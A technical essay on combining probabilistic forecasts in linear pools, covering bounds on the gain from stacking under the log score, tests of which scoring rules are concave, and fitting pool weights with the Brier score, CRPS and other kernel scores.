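Yao, Pirš and colleagues, in *Appendices to "Bayesian hierarchical stacking"*, work through a case with an exact solution. The outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between −3 and 1. Member 1 spreads 99% of its probability evenly from −4 to 0 and the other 1% evenly from 0 to 2. Member 2 does the reverse, with 99% from 0 to 2 and 1% from −4 to 0. The densities and expected log scores are:

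| | Density if y is below 0 (75% of outcomes) | Density if y is above 0 (25%) | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.2475 | 0.005 | −2.372 |
| Member 2 | 0.0025 | 0.495 | −4.669 |
| Optimal pool | 0.1875 | 0.125 | −1.775 |
| True distribution | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.386 |
| Hindsight-best | 0.2475 | 0.495 | −1.223 |

Member 1 has the higher density at every outcome below 0 and member 2 at every outcome above it. These two cases have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, which give an entropy of 0.562. The higher density is always 99 times the lower. Member 1 has the lower density a quarter of the time, so its expected log score falls short of the expected log of the higher density by ¼ × log 99 = 1.149. The gain from pooling is therefore at most 1.149 and at least that shortfall minus the entropy, which is 0.586.

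The optimal weight on member 1 is 0.755 and the actual gain is 0.596, so the pool gives a typical outcome about 1.8 times the density that member 1 does. Using the winning probabilities as weights would lower the gain by less than 0.0001. The gain is close to the lower bound because the winner's term, wₖpₖ(y), makes up almost all of the pool's density at every outcome.

The 1% that each member puts on the other's territory can be larger or smaller. The next table varies this overlap.

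| Overlap | Winner's density relative to the loser's | Optimal weight on member 1 | Lower bound on gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.750 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.755 | 0.586 | 0.596 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 0.813 | 0 | 0.092 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 0.917 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |

The members change from row to row, but the optimal pool is always the same forecast, with density 0.1875 below 0 and 0.125 above it. Without overlap, member 1 gives zero density to a quarter of the outcomes and scores minus infinity, while the pool scores −1.775. At an overlap of 0.25, member 1 alone matches the pool. At an overlap of 0.1, one member gives the outcome nine times the density that the other does, and the lower bound is already useless, although pooling still gains 0.092.

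Weights based on total log scores, as in Bayesian model averaging, move in the opposite direction. Ten outcomes with typical scores favour member 1 by odds of about 10 billion to 1 at an overlap of 0.01, and about 1,000 to 1 at 0.2. The smaller the overlap, the worse member 2 does on the outcomes it loses, and Bayesian averaging counts the full margin of every loss. Yao, Pirš and colleagues compare stacking to plurality voting, where the size of a win hardly matters. Concentrating member 2's 99% probability in the range from 0 to 1 would double its density on the outcomes it wins. The optimal weight on member 1 would fall only from 0.755 to 0.751, but the gain would rise from 0.596 to 0.766.

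### When winning probabilities are good weights

*Bayesian hierarchical stacking* gives general conditions under which the pattern in the example holds. It calls members locally separable, with constants L and ε, if the winner's log density is at least L above every rival's, except on outcomes whose total probability is at most ε. Taken literally, the published formula requires a lead over only one rival, but the proofs need a lead over all of them. The uniform example satisfies the condition with L = log 99 = 4.595 and ε = 0.

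Theorem 1 says that, for separable members, using the winning probabilities as weights gives a score within a constant times ε + e^(−L) of the optimum. The proof splits the pool's log score at an outcome won by k into three parts:

log wₖ + log pₖ(y) + log(1 + the other members' contributions divided by k's).

Choosing wₖ = πₖ maximises the average of the first two parts. The third is at most e^(−L)(1 − wₖ)/wₖ when the winner's lead is at least L, so it hardly affects the choice of weights if L is large. But the factor (1 − wₖ)/wₖ is large for a member that rarely wins. For a weight of 0.01 it is 99, so the theorem is of little use unless winners typically lead by much more than a factor of 100.

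If the lead is always at least L, so that ε = 0, a direct argument removes this constant. Take any weights w and divide the pool's density by πₖpₖ(y), where k is the winner. On the outcomes that k wins, the ratio is at most [wₖ + (1 − wₖ)e^(−L)]/πₖ. These outcomes have probability πₖ, which cancels the denominator, so the ratio's average over all outcomes is at most

∑ [wₖ + (1 − wₖ)e^(−L)] = 1 + (K − 1)e^(−L).

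The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the optimal pool's score is at most B − h + log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−L)). The pool that uses winning probabilities scores at least B − h, so it falls short of the optimal pool by at most the last term. In the uniform example that term is log(100/99) = 0.010, and adding it to the lower bound of 0.586 gives exactly the actual gain.

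Theorem 1 is about the score, so the optimal weights can be far from the winning probabilities. In Geweke and Amisano's four-period table, equal weights on three models are optimal, so model B gets a third of the weight even though it never gives the highest density. The leads in this table are small, and splitting all the weight between the two winners, A and C, lowers the score by only 0.0006 per period.

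By Theorem 2, if the members are separable and the optimal pool gives member k zero weight, then πₖ is at most e^(−L) + ε. Under the optimality condition, the ratio of an excluded member's density to the pool's averages at most 1. An excluded member contributes nothing to the pool, so on the outcomes it wins by at least L, its density is at least e^L times the pool's. These outcomes therefore have probability at most e^(−L), since otherwise they alone would push the average above 1.

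With a lead of log 99, an excluded member can win at most about 1% of the time. With a lead of log 3, it can win up to a third of the time, which is consistent with the last row of the overlap table, where member 2 wins 25% of outcomes and gets no weight. To get positive weight, a member has to win by enough, and the rarer its wins, the larger the margins have to be. The overlap table therefore contradicts Yao's claim that a model gets positive weight as long as it beats all the others on some subset of the data, however badly it does elsewhere.

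Yao's related warning, that the member with the largest stacking weight need not be the best one to use alone, holds in general. That member may score best on most outcomes and extremely badly on the rest. Yao therefore advises against discarding members because their weights are small.

### A lower bound from the size and frequency of the leads

Theorem 3 replaces the shortfall and the entropy with quantities that are easier to reason about. Let ρ be the largest winning probability. Any single member j loses with probability at least 1 − ρ, and on all but ε of the outcomes the winner leads by at least L, so j's shortfall is at least L(1 − ρ − ε). The entropy is at most log K. Hence the optimal pool's gain over the best member is at least

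L(1 − ρ − ε) − log K.

The published theorem has L(1 − ρ)(1 − ε) in place of the first term, which is slightly larger, and includes an error term of order ε + e^(−L). When ε = 0, the two expressions are equal and the bound needs no error term, because the pool always scores at least B − h.

Yao, Pirš and colleagues also give a sharper version. If the most frequent winner has probability ρ, the entropy is largest when the other K − 1 members share the remaining wins equally, so log K can be replaced by

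−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log[(1 − ρ)/(K − 1)].

With two members, this is the exact entropy. In the uniform example, the log K version guarantees a gain of 0.456 and the sharper version 0.586. The difference matters most when one member nearly always wins. If one of two members wins 90% of the time, the log K version guarantees a gain only when the winner's density is always more than 1,024 times the loser's. The sharper version requires a factor of about 26.

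The quantity 1 − ρ is a rough measure of how diverse the members are. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* argues that a divergence between the members' forecasts is a poor substitute because it does not account for the truth. Two members can disagree greatly about outcomes that never occur, in which case pooling them gains nothing.

The proofs of Theorems 1 and 3 split log(wₖpₖ) into a sum, which concavity alone does not justify. Only the proof of Theorem 2 starts from concavity, and it also uses the form of the log score's derivative. The remark in the appendices that most of the proofs use only concavity is therefore an overstatement.

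### Letting the choice depend on the inputs

Forecasters often know something about each case before they forecast it, such as the state where a poll took place or the arsenic level in a well. They can choose a model to suit these inputs, though not the outcome, which hasn't happened yet. Theorem 4 gives an estimate of the gain from choosing a model this way.

Let Iₖ be the set of inputs for which member k has the best expected log score. Pointwise selection uses member k whenever the input falls in Iₖ. The theorem assumes that these sets are known exactly and that, on inputs in Iₖ, member k's log score exceeds every other member's by at least L for almost any outcome. If ρ_X is the probability of the most common set, pointwise selection then beats the optimal fixed-weight pool by at least −log ρ_X, up to an error of order ε + e^(−L).

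The proof uses the two-sided bound again. Under strong separation, the fixed-weight pool scores about B − h, and pointwise selection scores almost B because it picks the winner in advance. The difference is about h, which is at least −log ρ_X because every πₖ is at most ρ_X. In the uniform example, if an input revealed the sign of the outcome, choosing the forecaster by that input would score −1.223, compared with −1.775 for the pool. The improvement of 0.552 is almost the whole entropy, while the lower bound −log ρ_X is only 0.288.

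A second example from *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* has much weaker separation between the members. The input x is uniform between 0 and 1, and an event occurs with probability x. One member always forecasts 0.5 and the other forecasts √x, which is too high everywhere. The constant forecast is correct for someone who cannot see x, but its expected log score is −0.69, worse than the −0.58 of √x. The constant forecast still scores better when x is between about 0.25 and 0.67. The best fixed-weight pool scores about −0.57, choosing the better member for each x scores about −0.56, and forecasting the true probability scores −0.50. Choosing by input improves the score only slightly over the fixed-weight pool because neither member is far ahead of the other for most inputs.

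The theorem's weak point is that it requires exact knowledge of the sets Iₖ. With a single outcome at each input, the member that looks best there may have been lucky, and collecting more data often adds new inputs to assess. To address this, *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* lets the weights vary with the input but pulls them towards common values.

### Estimating the gain from past forecasts

The table of past densities used to fit the weights is also enough to estimate all these quantities:

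1. For each outcome, find the highest density in the row and record which member gave it.
2. Estimate each winning probability by the member's share of the wins, and compute the entropy of these shares.
3. Average the logarithms of the highest densities to get the hindsight-best score.
4. Subtract the best single member's average log score to get its shortfall, then subtract the entropy to get the lower bound on the gain. If the result is negative, use zero.

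The two-sided bound holds exactly within the table, because its derivation applies to a finite list of equally weighted outcomes as well as to the true distribution. Fitting the pool is usually quick enough to measure its gain on the table directly. The bounds help explain that gain and show how far the pool still falls short of hindsight.

Another upper limit on the pool's gain is often tighter when members are similar. It uses the ratio of each other member's density to the best member's, averaged over the outcomes. If any of these averages is above 1, the gain is at most the logarithm of the largest one, by the same argument that limits how much more the multiplicative update can improve the score. Otherwise, the best member alone is the optimal pool and the gain is zero.

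Geweke and Amisano's two small tables give very different results from the same steps. All figures are per period.

| | Two-period table | Four-period table |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | A | B |
| Its average log score | −0.916 | −0.003 |
| Hindsight-best score | 0 | 0.159 |
| Shortfall | 0.916 | 0.161 |
| Entropy of the wins | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Lower bound on the gain | 0.223 | 0 |
| Upper limit from density ratios | 0.318 | 0.020 |
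| Actual gain of the optimal pool | 0.318 | 0.003 |

In both tables, the best single model never has the highest density in any period, but it is best overall because it never does badly. In the two-period table, B and C each have by far the highest density in one period, so the lower bound guarantees a sizeable gain over A. In the four-period table, the densities are all within a factor of two, the entropy is much larger than the shortfall, the lower bound is zero, and the pool gains almost nothing.

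Near-copies of a member weaken the lower bound even though they don't change the optimal pool, as Yao and colleagues showed for exact copies. If the uniform example had two slightly different versions of member 2, each winning half of the outcomes above 0, the entropy would rise from 0.562 to 0.736 and the lower bound on the gain would drop from 0.586 to about 0.413. Neither version would lead the other by much, so the separation condition would fail on a quarter of the outcomes and Theorem 3 would give no guarantee. Crediting all of those wins to one version restores the original bound almost exactly, since the lower bound holds for any assignment of outcomes to members.

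### Why hindsight-best scores flatter

Even with exact densities and unlimited data, the shortfall overstates what pooling could gain, because part of the winner's lead is luck. Suppose that outcomes follow a bell curve centred on 0 and that two members forecast bell curves centred on −0.5 and 0.5, all with a standard deviation of 1. Each member wins half the time and has a shortfall of 0.399. The optimal pool, which is equally weighted, gains 0.113 over either member. A perfect forecaster would gain 0.125, so no forecast could gain even a third of the shortfall.

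Errors in the densities add a second bias. *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies the same problem in choosing among programs that solve logic puzzles. Researchers in that field compare real selection methods with a "virtual best solver", which uses whichever program was fastest on each problem. Many of the programs make random choices, so their running times vary between runs, and the usual practice was to run each program once and keep the fastest time. If a program's running times follow an exponential distribution, the virtual best of 20 copies looks 20 times as fast as the program itself, although the copies are identical.

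They then measured the bias on 50 random problems from solver competitions, running 21 randomised programs 50 times on each. The score was the average running time in seconds, with an unfinished run counted as ten times the 5,000-second limit. The best single program scored 21,350 and the usual virtual best scored 5,961. A corrected version, which chose the program with the best average over the 50 runs of each problem, scored 8,367. About 16% of the usual virtual best's apparent advantage over the best single program therefore came from chance. The bias grew with the number of randomised programs and shrank with the number of runs averaged.

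Leave-one-out densities estimated by simulation carry the same kind of error. If ten members were identical, and the simulation error in each log density were normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimated hindsight-best score would exceed every member's true score by about 0.154 per outcome. A similar remedy is to use one batch of simulation draws to find the winner and a separate batch to score it. This removes the simulation error from the estimated score, but not the luck in the outcomes.

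The lower bound is less prone to this error. With ten identical members sharing the wins equally, the entropy would be 2.303, so a spurious shortfall of 0.154 would still not guarantee any gain. In a short record, though, the estimated entropy tends to be too low, because members that rarely win may not have won yet. With six members and two years of monthly forecasts, there are only 24 outcomes for estimating six winning probabilities. The lower bound is then too high on average, and so is the fitted pool's own gain, because its weights were fitted to those 24 outcomes. The fairest estimate of the gain compares the pool with the member that would have been selected from the same record, using later outcomes that played no part in fitting the pool or selecting the member.

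## Testing whether another scoring rule is concave

Meteorologists mostly judge forecasts of numerical quantities by the CRPS, and other fields prefer other scores, so a pool's weights may need to be optimized for a score other than the log score. If that score is concave, the averaging inequality still holds, every local maximum of the fitting objective is a global maximum, and the optimality condition still identifies the best weights. A proper score isn't necessarily concave, so each rule needs its own check, which is usually a short calculation.

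### The test

Fix an outcome y and pick two forecasts, P₀ and P₁. The pools of the two lie on the straight line

Pₜ = (1 − t)P₀ + tP₁, with t between 0 and 1.

Let φ(t) = S(Pₜ, y) be the score along this line. A smooth rule is concave if and only if φ″(t) ≤ 0 for every t, every pair of forecasts and every outcome. Checking pairs is enough because a larger pool can be built by pooling two forecasts at a time. If φ has kinks or jumps, it is easier to look for a case where φ(½) is below the average of φ(0) and φ(1), which would disprove concavity.

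Some rules can be shown to be concave without calculus. A sum or integral of concave rules is concave. A rule is also concave if it is a concave function of the forecast's mean, the probability it gives to an event, or its cumulative distribution at a threshold, because the pool's value for each of these is the weighted average of the members' values. A forecast's variance, quantiles and conditional probabilities don't average this way, and most of the failures below involve features like these.

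### Rules that pass

For the log score, φ is the logarithm of a quantity that changes linearly with t, and

φ″(t) = −(p₁(y) − p₀(y))² / pₜ(y)².

For the quadratic score, 2p(y) − ∑ⱼ pⱼ², which differs from the Brier score only by a constant,

φ″(t) = −2 ∑ⱼ (p₁ⱼ − p₀ⱼ)².

For the CRPS, the sum becomes an integral of (F₁(x) − F₀(x))² over all thresholds x. None of these expressions can be positive.

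The quadratic score and the CRPS have curvature −2d(P₀, P₁) for every t and every outcome, where d is the rule's divergence. The score of a pool with weights w and 1 − w therefore exceeds its members' weighted average score by exactly w(1 − w)d(P₀, P₁). With forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 and equal weights, the Brier score's gap is 0.04 whether or not the event occurs, whereas the log score's gap was much larger if it did.

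Both rules are kernel scores, and Allen and colleagues prove that all kernel scores are concave. A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two outcomes. It must be a function that places every outcome at a point in some space, possibly one with infinitely many dimensions, so that k(x, x′) is the dot product of the two points. The proof then has three steps:

1. Represent each forecast by the average position of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A pool's point is then the weighted average of its members' points.
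2. Write the score as minus half the squared distance between the forecast's point and the outcome's point.
3. The squared length of a weighted average of vectors is at most the weighted average of their squared lengths. Apply this to the vectors that run from the outcome's point to each member's point.

The proof covers any kind of outcome for which a kernel exists, including vectors, maps and networks. The energy score, −E‖X − y‖ + ½E‖X − X′‖, where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, extends the CRPS to forecasts of several quantities at once. The variogram score compares the differences between pairs of quantities, such as wind speeds at two sites, with the differences expected under the forecast. Krüger's list of kernel scores also includes the ranked probability score for ordered categories and the squared error of the forecast's mean. Versions of these scores that put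 extra weight on some outcomes, such as high winds, are generally kernel scores too.

A scoring rule can be concave without being a kernel score. The log score is not a kernel score, because kernel scores have symmetric divergences and its divergence is asymmetric. The quadratic score for continuous densities has a symmetric divergence, ∫(p − q)², but Waghmare and Ziegel show that it is not a kernel score either. It is concave because its curvature is −2∫(p₁ − p₀)².

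The censored likelihood score is a version of the log score for forecasters who care mainly about one region A of outcomes, such as large financial losses. It is log p(y) if the outcome y falls in A, and log(1 − P(A)) otherwise. This is the ordinary log score after merging all outcomes outside A into a single category. Merging is linear, so the censored score is also concave.

### The power family

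The power family, also called the Tsallis family, connects the log score to the quadratic score and continues beyond both. If outcome i occurs, a forecast p scores

pᵢ^(γ−1)/(γ − 1) − (1/γ) ∑ⱼ pⱼ^γ.

*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) writes the same rule as a loss, multiplied by γ(γ − 1). Without that factor, the rule is half the quadratic score at γ = 2. If the constant 1/(γ(γ − 1)) is also subtracted, it approaches the log score as γ approaches 1. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows the link to the log score through second derivatives. The expected score of an honest report is a sum of terms in pⱼ whose second derivatives are pⱼ^(γ−2), and at γ = 1 this is 1/pⱼ, the second derivative of pⱼ log pⱼ.

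Let δⱼ be the change in pⱼ from one end of the line to the other, so the δⱼ sum to zero. Differentiating the score twice gives

φ″ = (γ − 2) pᵢ^(γ−3) δᵢ² − (γ − 1) ∑ⱼ pⱼ^(γ−2) δⱼ².

When γ is between 1 and 2, neither term can be positive, so the rule is concave for any number of outcomes.

When γ is above 2, the first term is positive. Suppose the n − 1 outcomes that did not occur share the remaining probability equally and change by equal amounts. Their part of the sum is then (1 − pᵢ)^(γ−2) δᵢ²/(n − 1)^(γ−1), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. What remains is

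pᵢ^(γ−3) δᵢ² [(γ − 2) − (γ − 1)pᵢ],

which is positive whenever pᵢ is below (γ − 2)/(γ − 1). Every γ above 2 therefore fails if there are enough outcomes.

At γ = 3, three outcomes are enough for concavity to fail. Suppose one member forecasts (0, 0.5, 0.5), the other forecasts (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and the first outcome occurs. The members score −0.0833 and 0.0407, an average of −0.0213. The equal pool, (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), scores −0.0253, which is below that average.

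When γ is below 1, the second term is positive. Moving probability between two outcomes that did not occur leaves δᵢ at zero, so φ″ is positive. With only two outcomes this move is impossible, but φ″ is still positive when the forecast for the outcome that occurred is close to 1.

The power family is therefore concave for every number of outcomes exactly when γ lies between 1 and 2. For yes/no events, it is also concave when γ is between 3 and 5, so checking only yes/no forecasts can miss a failure of concavity with three categories. At γ = 3, the yes/no rule is the Brier score on a different scale.

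### A quicker test for yes/no events

For a yes/no event, every smooth proper rule has a weight function w(p), which is never negative and determines how the score changes with the forecast p:

- if the event occurs, the score's derivative is (1 − p)w(p);
- if it does not occur, the derivative is −p w(p).

Differentiating once more and requiring both results to be at most zero gives

−1/p ≤ w′(p)/w(p) ≤ 1/(1 − p) for all p between 0 and 1.

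*Composite Binary Losses* (2009) proves a more general version of this condition, which also covers losses whose forecast is a transformed probability, such as the log odds. The Brier score has w = 2, so the ratio in the middle is zero and the condition holds. The log score has w = 1/(p(1 − p)), so the ratio is −1/p + 1/(1 − p), which lies between the two limits.

Under the condition, rules with w(p) = p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1) are concave exactly when α and β are both between 0 and 1, inclusive. The log score is the case α = β = 0, and the Brier score is α = β = 1, up to scale. The boosting score, which comes from a machine-learning method that combines many weak classifiers, has α = β = −½, so it is not concave. It equals −2√((1 − p)/p) if the event occurs and −2√(p/(1 − p)) if it does not. If two members forecast 0 and 0.2 and the event does not occur, they score 0 and −1, but their equal pool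 of 0.1 scores −0.667, which is worse than their average score of −0.5.

The condition also limits the shape of w. It says that p w(p) never falls as p rises and that (1 − p)w(p) never rises. Rescale the rule so that w(½) = 1. Then for p below ½,

1/(2(1 − p)) ≤ w(p) ≤ 1/(2p),

and the limits swap places for p above ½. A rule that breaks these limits anywhere is not concave, although a rule can respect them and still fail. The spherical score has w = 1/(p² + (1 − p)²)^(3/2). After rescaling, its weight at p = 0.1 is 0.476, which is below the minimum of 0.556. *The Convexity and Design of Composite Multiclass Losses* (2012) draws these limits along with narrower ones for rules that must curve by at least a set amount everywhere. As the required curvature rises, the permitted region shrinks until it contains only w = 1, which is the Brier score.

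The upper limit implies that w(p) is at most ½w(½) times the log score's weight. A rule's divergence is an integral of its weight function, so the divergence is at most ½w(½) times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (Painsky and Wornell, 2018) proves such a bound for every smooth, strictly proper and concave rule for yes/no events. For the Brier score, the constant ½w(½) is 1. A pool that is close to the truth under the log score is therefore also close under all of these rules.

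The reverse is false, since a forecast of 0 for an event with probability 0.01 loses only 0.0001 under the Brier score but infinitely much under the log score. Concavity is sufficient but not necessary for the original bound. The spherical score also satisfies a similar bound, but the boosting score does not, because its loss grows much faster than the log score's as the forecast nears the wrong extreme.

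### Rules that fail

The spherical score divides the probability given to the outcome by the length of the forecast's vector, and it is not concave. If two members forecast 0.1 and 0.5 and the event occurs, their scores are 0.1/√0.82 = 0.110 and 0.5/√0.5 = 0.707, an average of 0.409, but the pool's forecast of 0.3 scores 0.3/√0.58 = 0.394. When the event occurs, the score is convex in the forecast up to about 0.36 and concave above that, so the pool of two different forecasts below 0.36 scores less than the average of their scores.

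Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, found a related difference between rules. Suppose an event has probability 0.7 and two forecasters put it at 0.8 and 0.6. The overconfident forecast has the better expected spherical score, the cautious one has the better expected log score, and their expected Brier scores are equal. Pooling usually makes forecasts more cautious, so it is unsurprising that the spherical score can penalise it. But the result doesn't prove that the spherical score isn't concave, since it compares expected scores rather than scores at a fixed outcome.

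**Dawid–Sebastiani score.** This rule uses only the forecast's mean m and variance σ². In one dimension it is

−log σ² − (y − m)²/σ².

If two members have the same mean but variances of 1 and 9, and the outcome equals that mean, they score 0 and −2.197, an average of −1.099. The pool has a variance of 5 and scores −1.609, below that average.

With equal means, φ″ is positive whenever the squared error is less than half the pool's variance. If outcomes follow a normal distribution with the pool's mean and variance, this happens about 52% of the time, so concavity fails for more than just rare outcomes. The Dawid–Sebastiani score is equivalent to the log score for normal forecasts, but a pool of two normals with different variances is not normal, and the score replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. The log score of the actual pool in this example is −1.324,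 better than its members' average of −1.468.

**Hyvärinen score.** The Hyvärinen score depends on the slope and curvature of the log density at the outcome:

−2 (log p)″(y) − ((log p)′(y))².

The Hyvärinen score is not concave. It is −2 times the curvature (second derivative) of the log density at the outcome, minus the square of the slope there. (Waghmare and Ziegel use half this amount.) Multiplying the density by a constant doesn't change the score, so modellers use it when they know the density's shape but can't compute the constant that makes it integrate to one. Suppose two equally weighted members are normal distributions centred on −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the outcome is 0. Each member's log density has a curvature of −1 and a slope of −1 or 1, so each scores 2 − 1 = 1. In the pool, the slopes cancel and the curvature is zero, so the pool scores 0, which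 is below the members' average of 1.

The Hyvärinen score ignores constant factors in a density, which causes another problem for pooling. If two members are far apart, the pool's density is almost exactly w₁p₁ near outcomes where the first member's density is concentrated. Since w₁ is a constant factor, the score then provides very little information about what the weights should be.

The **conditional likelihood score** also focuses on a region A. If the outcome falls in A, the score is log(p(y)/P(A)), and otherwise it is zero. Unlike the censored score, it divides out the total probability the forecast gave to A. Suppose the outcomes are a large loss, a small loss and a gain, and A consists of the two losses. One member forecasts (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the other forecasts (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), and the large loss occurs. Given a loss, the members put the chance of a large one at 0.5 and 0.125, so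 their average score is −1.386. The equally weighted pool puts it at 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and scores −1.609, which is lower, so the score is not concave. The censored score is log 0.1 for all three forecasts.

**Pinball loss at one quantile level.** The pinball loss depends on a single quantile q of the forecast. At level 0.9, the penalty is 0.1 for each unit by which q exceeds the outcome and 0.9 for each unit by which it falls short. If the concentrated member is uniform between −1 and 1 and the diffuse member is uniform between −10 and 10, their 0.9 quantiles are 0.8 and 8, which average 4.4. The pool's 0.9 quantile is 6, because nearly all of its upper tail comes from the diffuse member. If the outcome is 0, the members score −0.08 and −0.80, and the pool scores −0.60, which is below their average of −0.44.

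Krüger points out that the pinball loss is not a kernel score even at the median, where it is half the absolute error. The loss at the median also fails the test for concavity. In a pool of two forecasts, a concentrated one can keep the pool's median close to its own, which gives a large loss when the outcome lands near the other forecast's median.

Epidemiologists often collect forecasts as a list of quantiles and assess them with the **weighted interval score**. With the usual weights, this score is minus twice the average pinball loss over the listed levels. At levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, when the outcome is 0, the two uniform members score −0.587 on average and the pool scores −0.80.

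Adding levels doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a forecast puts probability m on the value 100 and the rest on 0, and the outcome is 0. As m rises, each quantile stays at 0 until it jumps to 100, so the score falls in steps. A concave function can't jump in the interior of its domain, so the score isn't concave for any finite list of levels. For example, if the two highest levels are 0.975 and 0.99, and the members put 0% and 2.2% on the value 100, the pool puts 1.1% there. That is enough to move its 0.99 quantile to 100, so it gets the same score as the worse member.

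The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all levels between 0 and 1. It is concave, even though the pinball loss at any single level is not. For outcomes in a fixed range, the weighted interval score's violations of concavity shrink as its levels become more closely spaced.

### The classification

In the counterexamples, the two members have equal weights.

| Rule | Concave? | Proof or counterexample |
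|---|---|---|
| Log | Yes | Logarithm of a linear quantity |
| Brier, quadratic | Yes | φ″ = −2 ∑ⱼ (p₁ⱼ − p₀ⱼ)² |
| CRPS, ranked probability score | Yes | Brier scores added up over thresholds |
| Energy, variogram and all other kernel scores | Yes | Minus a squared distance to a point that is linear in the forecast |
| Squared error of the mean | Yes | The pool's mean is the average of the members' means |
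| Censored likelihood | Yes | Log score after merging categories |
| Power family, γ from 1 to 2 | Yes | Neither term of φ″ can be positive |
| Power family, other γ | No | γ = 3 with three outcomes: pool −0.0253, members' average −0.0213 |
| Boosting | No | Forecasts 0 and 0.2, no event: pool −0.667, average −0.5 |
| Spherical | No | Forecasts 0.1 and 0.5, event occurs: pool 0.394, average 0.409 |
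| Dawid–Sebastiani | No | Equal means, variances 1 and 9, outcome at the mean: pool −1.609, average −1.099 |
| Hyvärinen | No | Unit-variance normals at −1 and 1, outcome 0: pool 0, average 1 |
| Conditional likelihood | No | Same probability for the outcome, different totals for the region: pool −1.609, average −1.386 |
| Pinball, one level | No | Uniform members of width 2 and 20, level 0.9, outcome 0: pool −0.60, average −0.44 |
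| Weighted interval, finite list of levels | No | Same members, levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, outcome 0: pool −0.80, average −0.587 |

### What failure costs

Without concavity, a pool can score below its members' average, so it is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well, in expectation, as picking a member at random. If outcomes follow the pool's own distribution, propriety alone ensures that the pool's expected score is at least as high as every member's. The pool's expected score can therefore fall below the members' average only if outcomes follow a different distribution. In the spherical example, the pool scores 0.015 below the average if the event occurs and 0.069 above it otherwise. Its expected score is below the average only if the event's true probability is above about 82%, although neither member put it above 50%.

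The more serious problem is that the search for weights may stop at a local optimum, where every small change in the weights lowers the score but some large change would raise it.

The average score has only one peak when the data consist of one yes/no event repeated many times with the same forecasts. If the event occurs with frequency f, the derivative of the average score with respect to the pooled forecast p is (f − p)w(p), where w is the rule's weight function. The score therefore rises until p reaches f and falls afterwards, whether or not the rule is concave. *Composite Binary Losses* proves this for every proper rule with a smooth weight function, and notes that a sum of single-peaked functions can have several peaks. Fitting pool weights always involves such a sum, because the members' forecasts change from one event to the next.

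The average score can fail to be concave with only two events. Suppose member A gave them probabilities of 0.10 and 0.32, member B gave them 0.30 and 0.10, and both occurred. The table shows the pool's average scores.

| Weight on A | Spherical score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.252 | −1.753 |
| 0.25 | 0.248 | −1.625 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | −1.585 |
| 0.75 | 0.256 | −1.613 |
| 1 | 0.268 | −1.721 |

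The log score has one peak, at a weight of 0.52 on A. The spherical score has two, at weights of 0 and 1, and is lowest at about 0.31. The best pool under the spherical score is A alone. The best pool still scores at least as well as the best single member, because that result doesn't depend on concavity, but this is only useful if the search finds the best pool. A search that starts with a weight of 0.25 on A ends at B and scores 0.252, while selecting A would have scored 0.268.

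## Fitting pool weights with the Brier score, the CRPS and other kernel scores

Kernel scores are concave, so a simple search finds the best pool weights, as it does with the log score. Unlike the log score, they also make the pool's average score a quadratic function of the weights, so fitting the weights is a routine calculation and the gain from pooling has an exact formula.

### A quadratic objective

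In terms of its kernel k, a kernel score is

S(P, y) = E k(X, y) − ½ E k(X, X′) − ½ k(y, y),

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast P. A draw from a pool comes from member i with probability wᵢ. The first term is therefore a weighted sum over members, and the second is a weighted sum over pairs of members. Averaged over the past outcomes, the pool's score is

∑ᵢ cᵢwᵢ − ½ ∑ᵢ∑ⱼ Aᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ + a constant,

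where cᵢ is the average of E k(Xᵢ, y) and Aᵢⱼ is the average of E k(Xᵢ, Xⱼ). Allen and colleagues show that finding the weights is then a convex quadratic programme, which means minimising a bowl-shaped quadratic function under linear constraints. Here the constraints are that the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Standard software solves such problems quickly, and it needs only the averages cᵢ and Aᵢⱼ. With ten members, those are 65 numbers, however many outcomes the record contains. The log score has no such summary, so its search needs the whole table of densities.

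For the Brier score of yes/no events, fitting the pool weights is a least-squares regression of the outcomes, coded 1 and 0, on the members' forecasts, with non-negative coefficients that sum to one. For the CRPS, fitting the weights requires only the average distances between each member's draws and the outcome, and between the draws of each pair of members.

The quadratic form applies to any kind of outcome that has a kernel, not just single numbers, and to some combinations other than the linear pool. When each member's forecast is a sample of values, Allen and colleagues rank the values and give each rank its own weight, so a member can count for more in one part of the range than in another. On operational wind speed forecasts, this was 10–18% more accurate than a linear pool with fitted weights and 20–30% more accurate than one with equal weights.

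An older paper, *Optimal Linear Opinion Pools*, derives the best weights under quadratic loss from theory rather than from a record of past forecasts. It considers Bayesians who share a prior but have seen different data, including data that are not conditionally independent given the unknown quantity.

### The exact gain over the average member

For kernel scores, Krüger gives the exact size of the gap in the averaging inequality, for any number of members. The proof uses the geometry behind concavity, in which each forecast and each outcome is a point and the score is minus half the squared distance between them. Let mᵢ be member i's point, m = ∑ wᵢmᵢ the pool's point and z the outcome's. Then

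∑ wᵢ‖mᵢ − z‖² = ‖m − z‖² + ∑ wᵢ‖mᵢ − m‖².

The cross terms vanish because they contain ∑ wᵢ(mᵢ − m), which is zero. Multiplying by −½ and rearranging gives

pool's score = weighted average of the members' scores + ∑ wᵢ d(Pᵢ, P_w).

The last term is the members' disagreement. It also equals a sum over pairs of members,

disagreement = ∑ᵢ<ⱼ wᵢwⱼ d(Pᵢ, Pⱼ),

which is easier to compute because it doesn't involve the pool.

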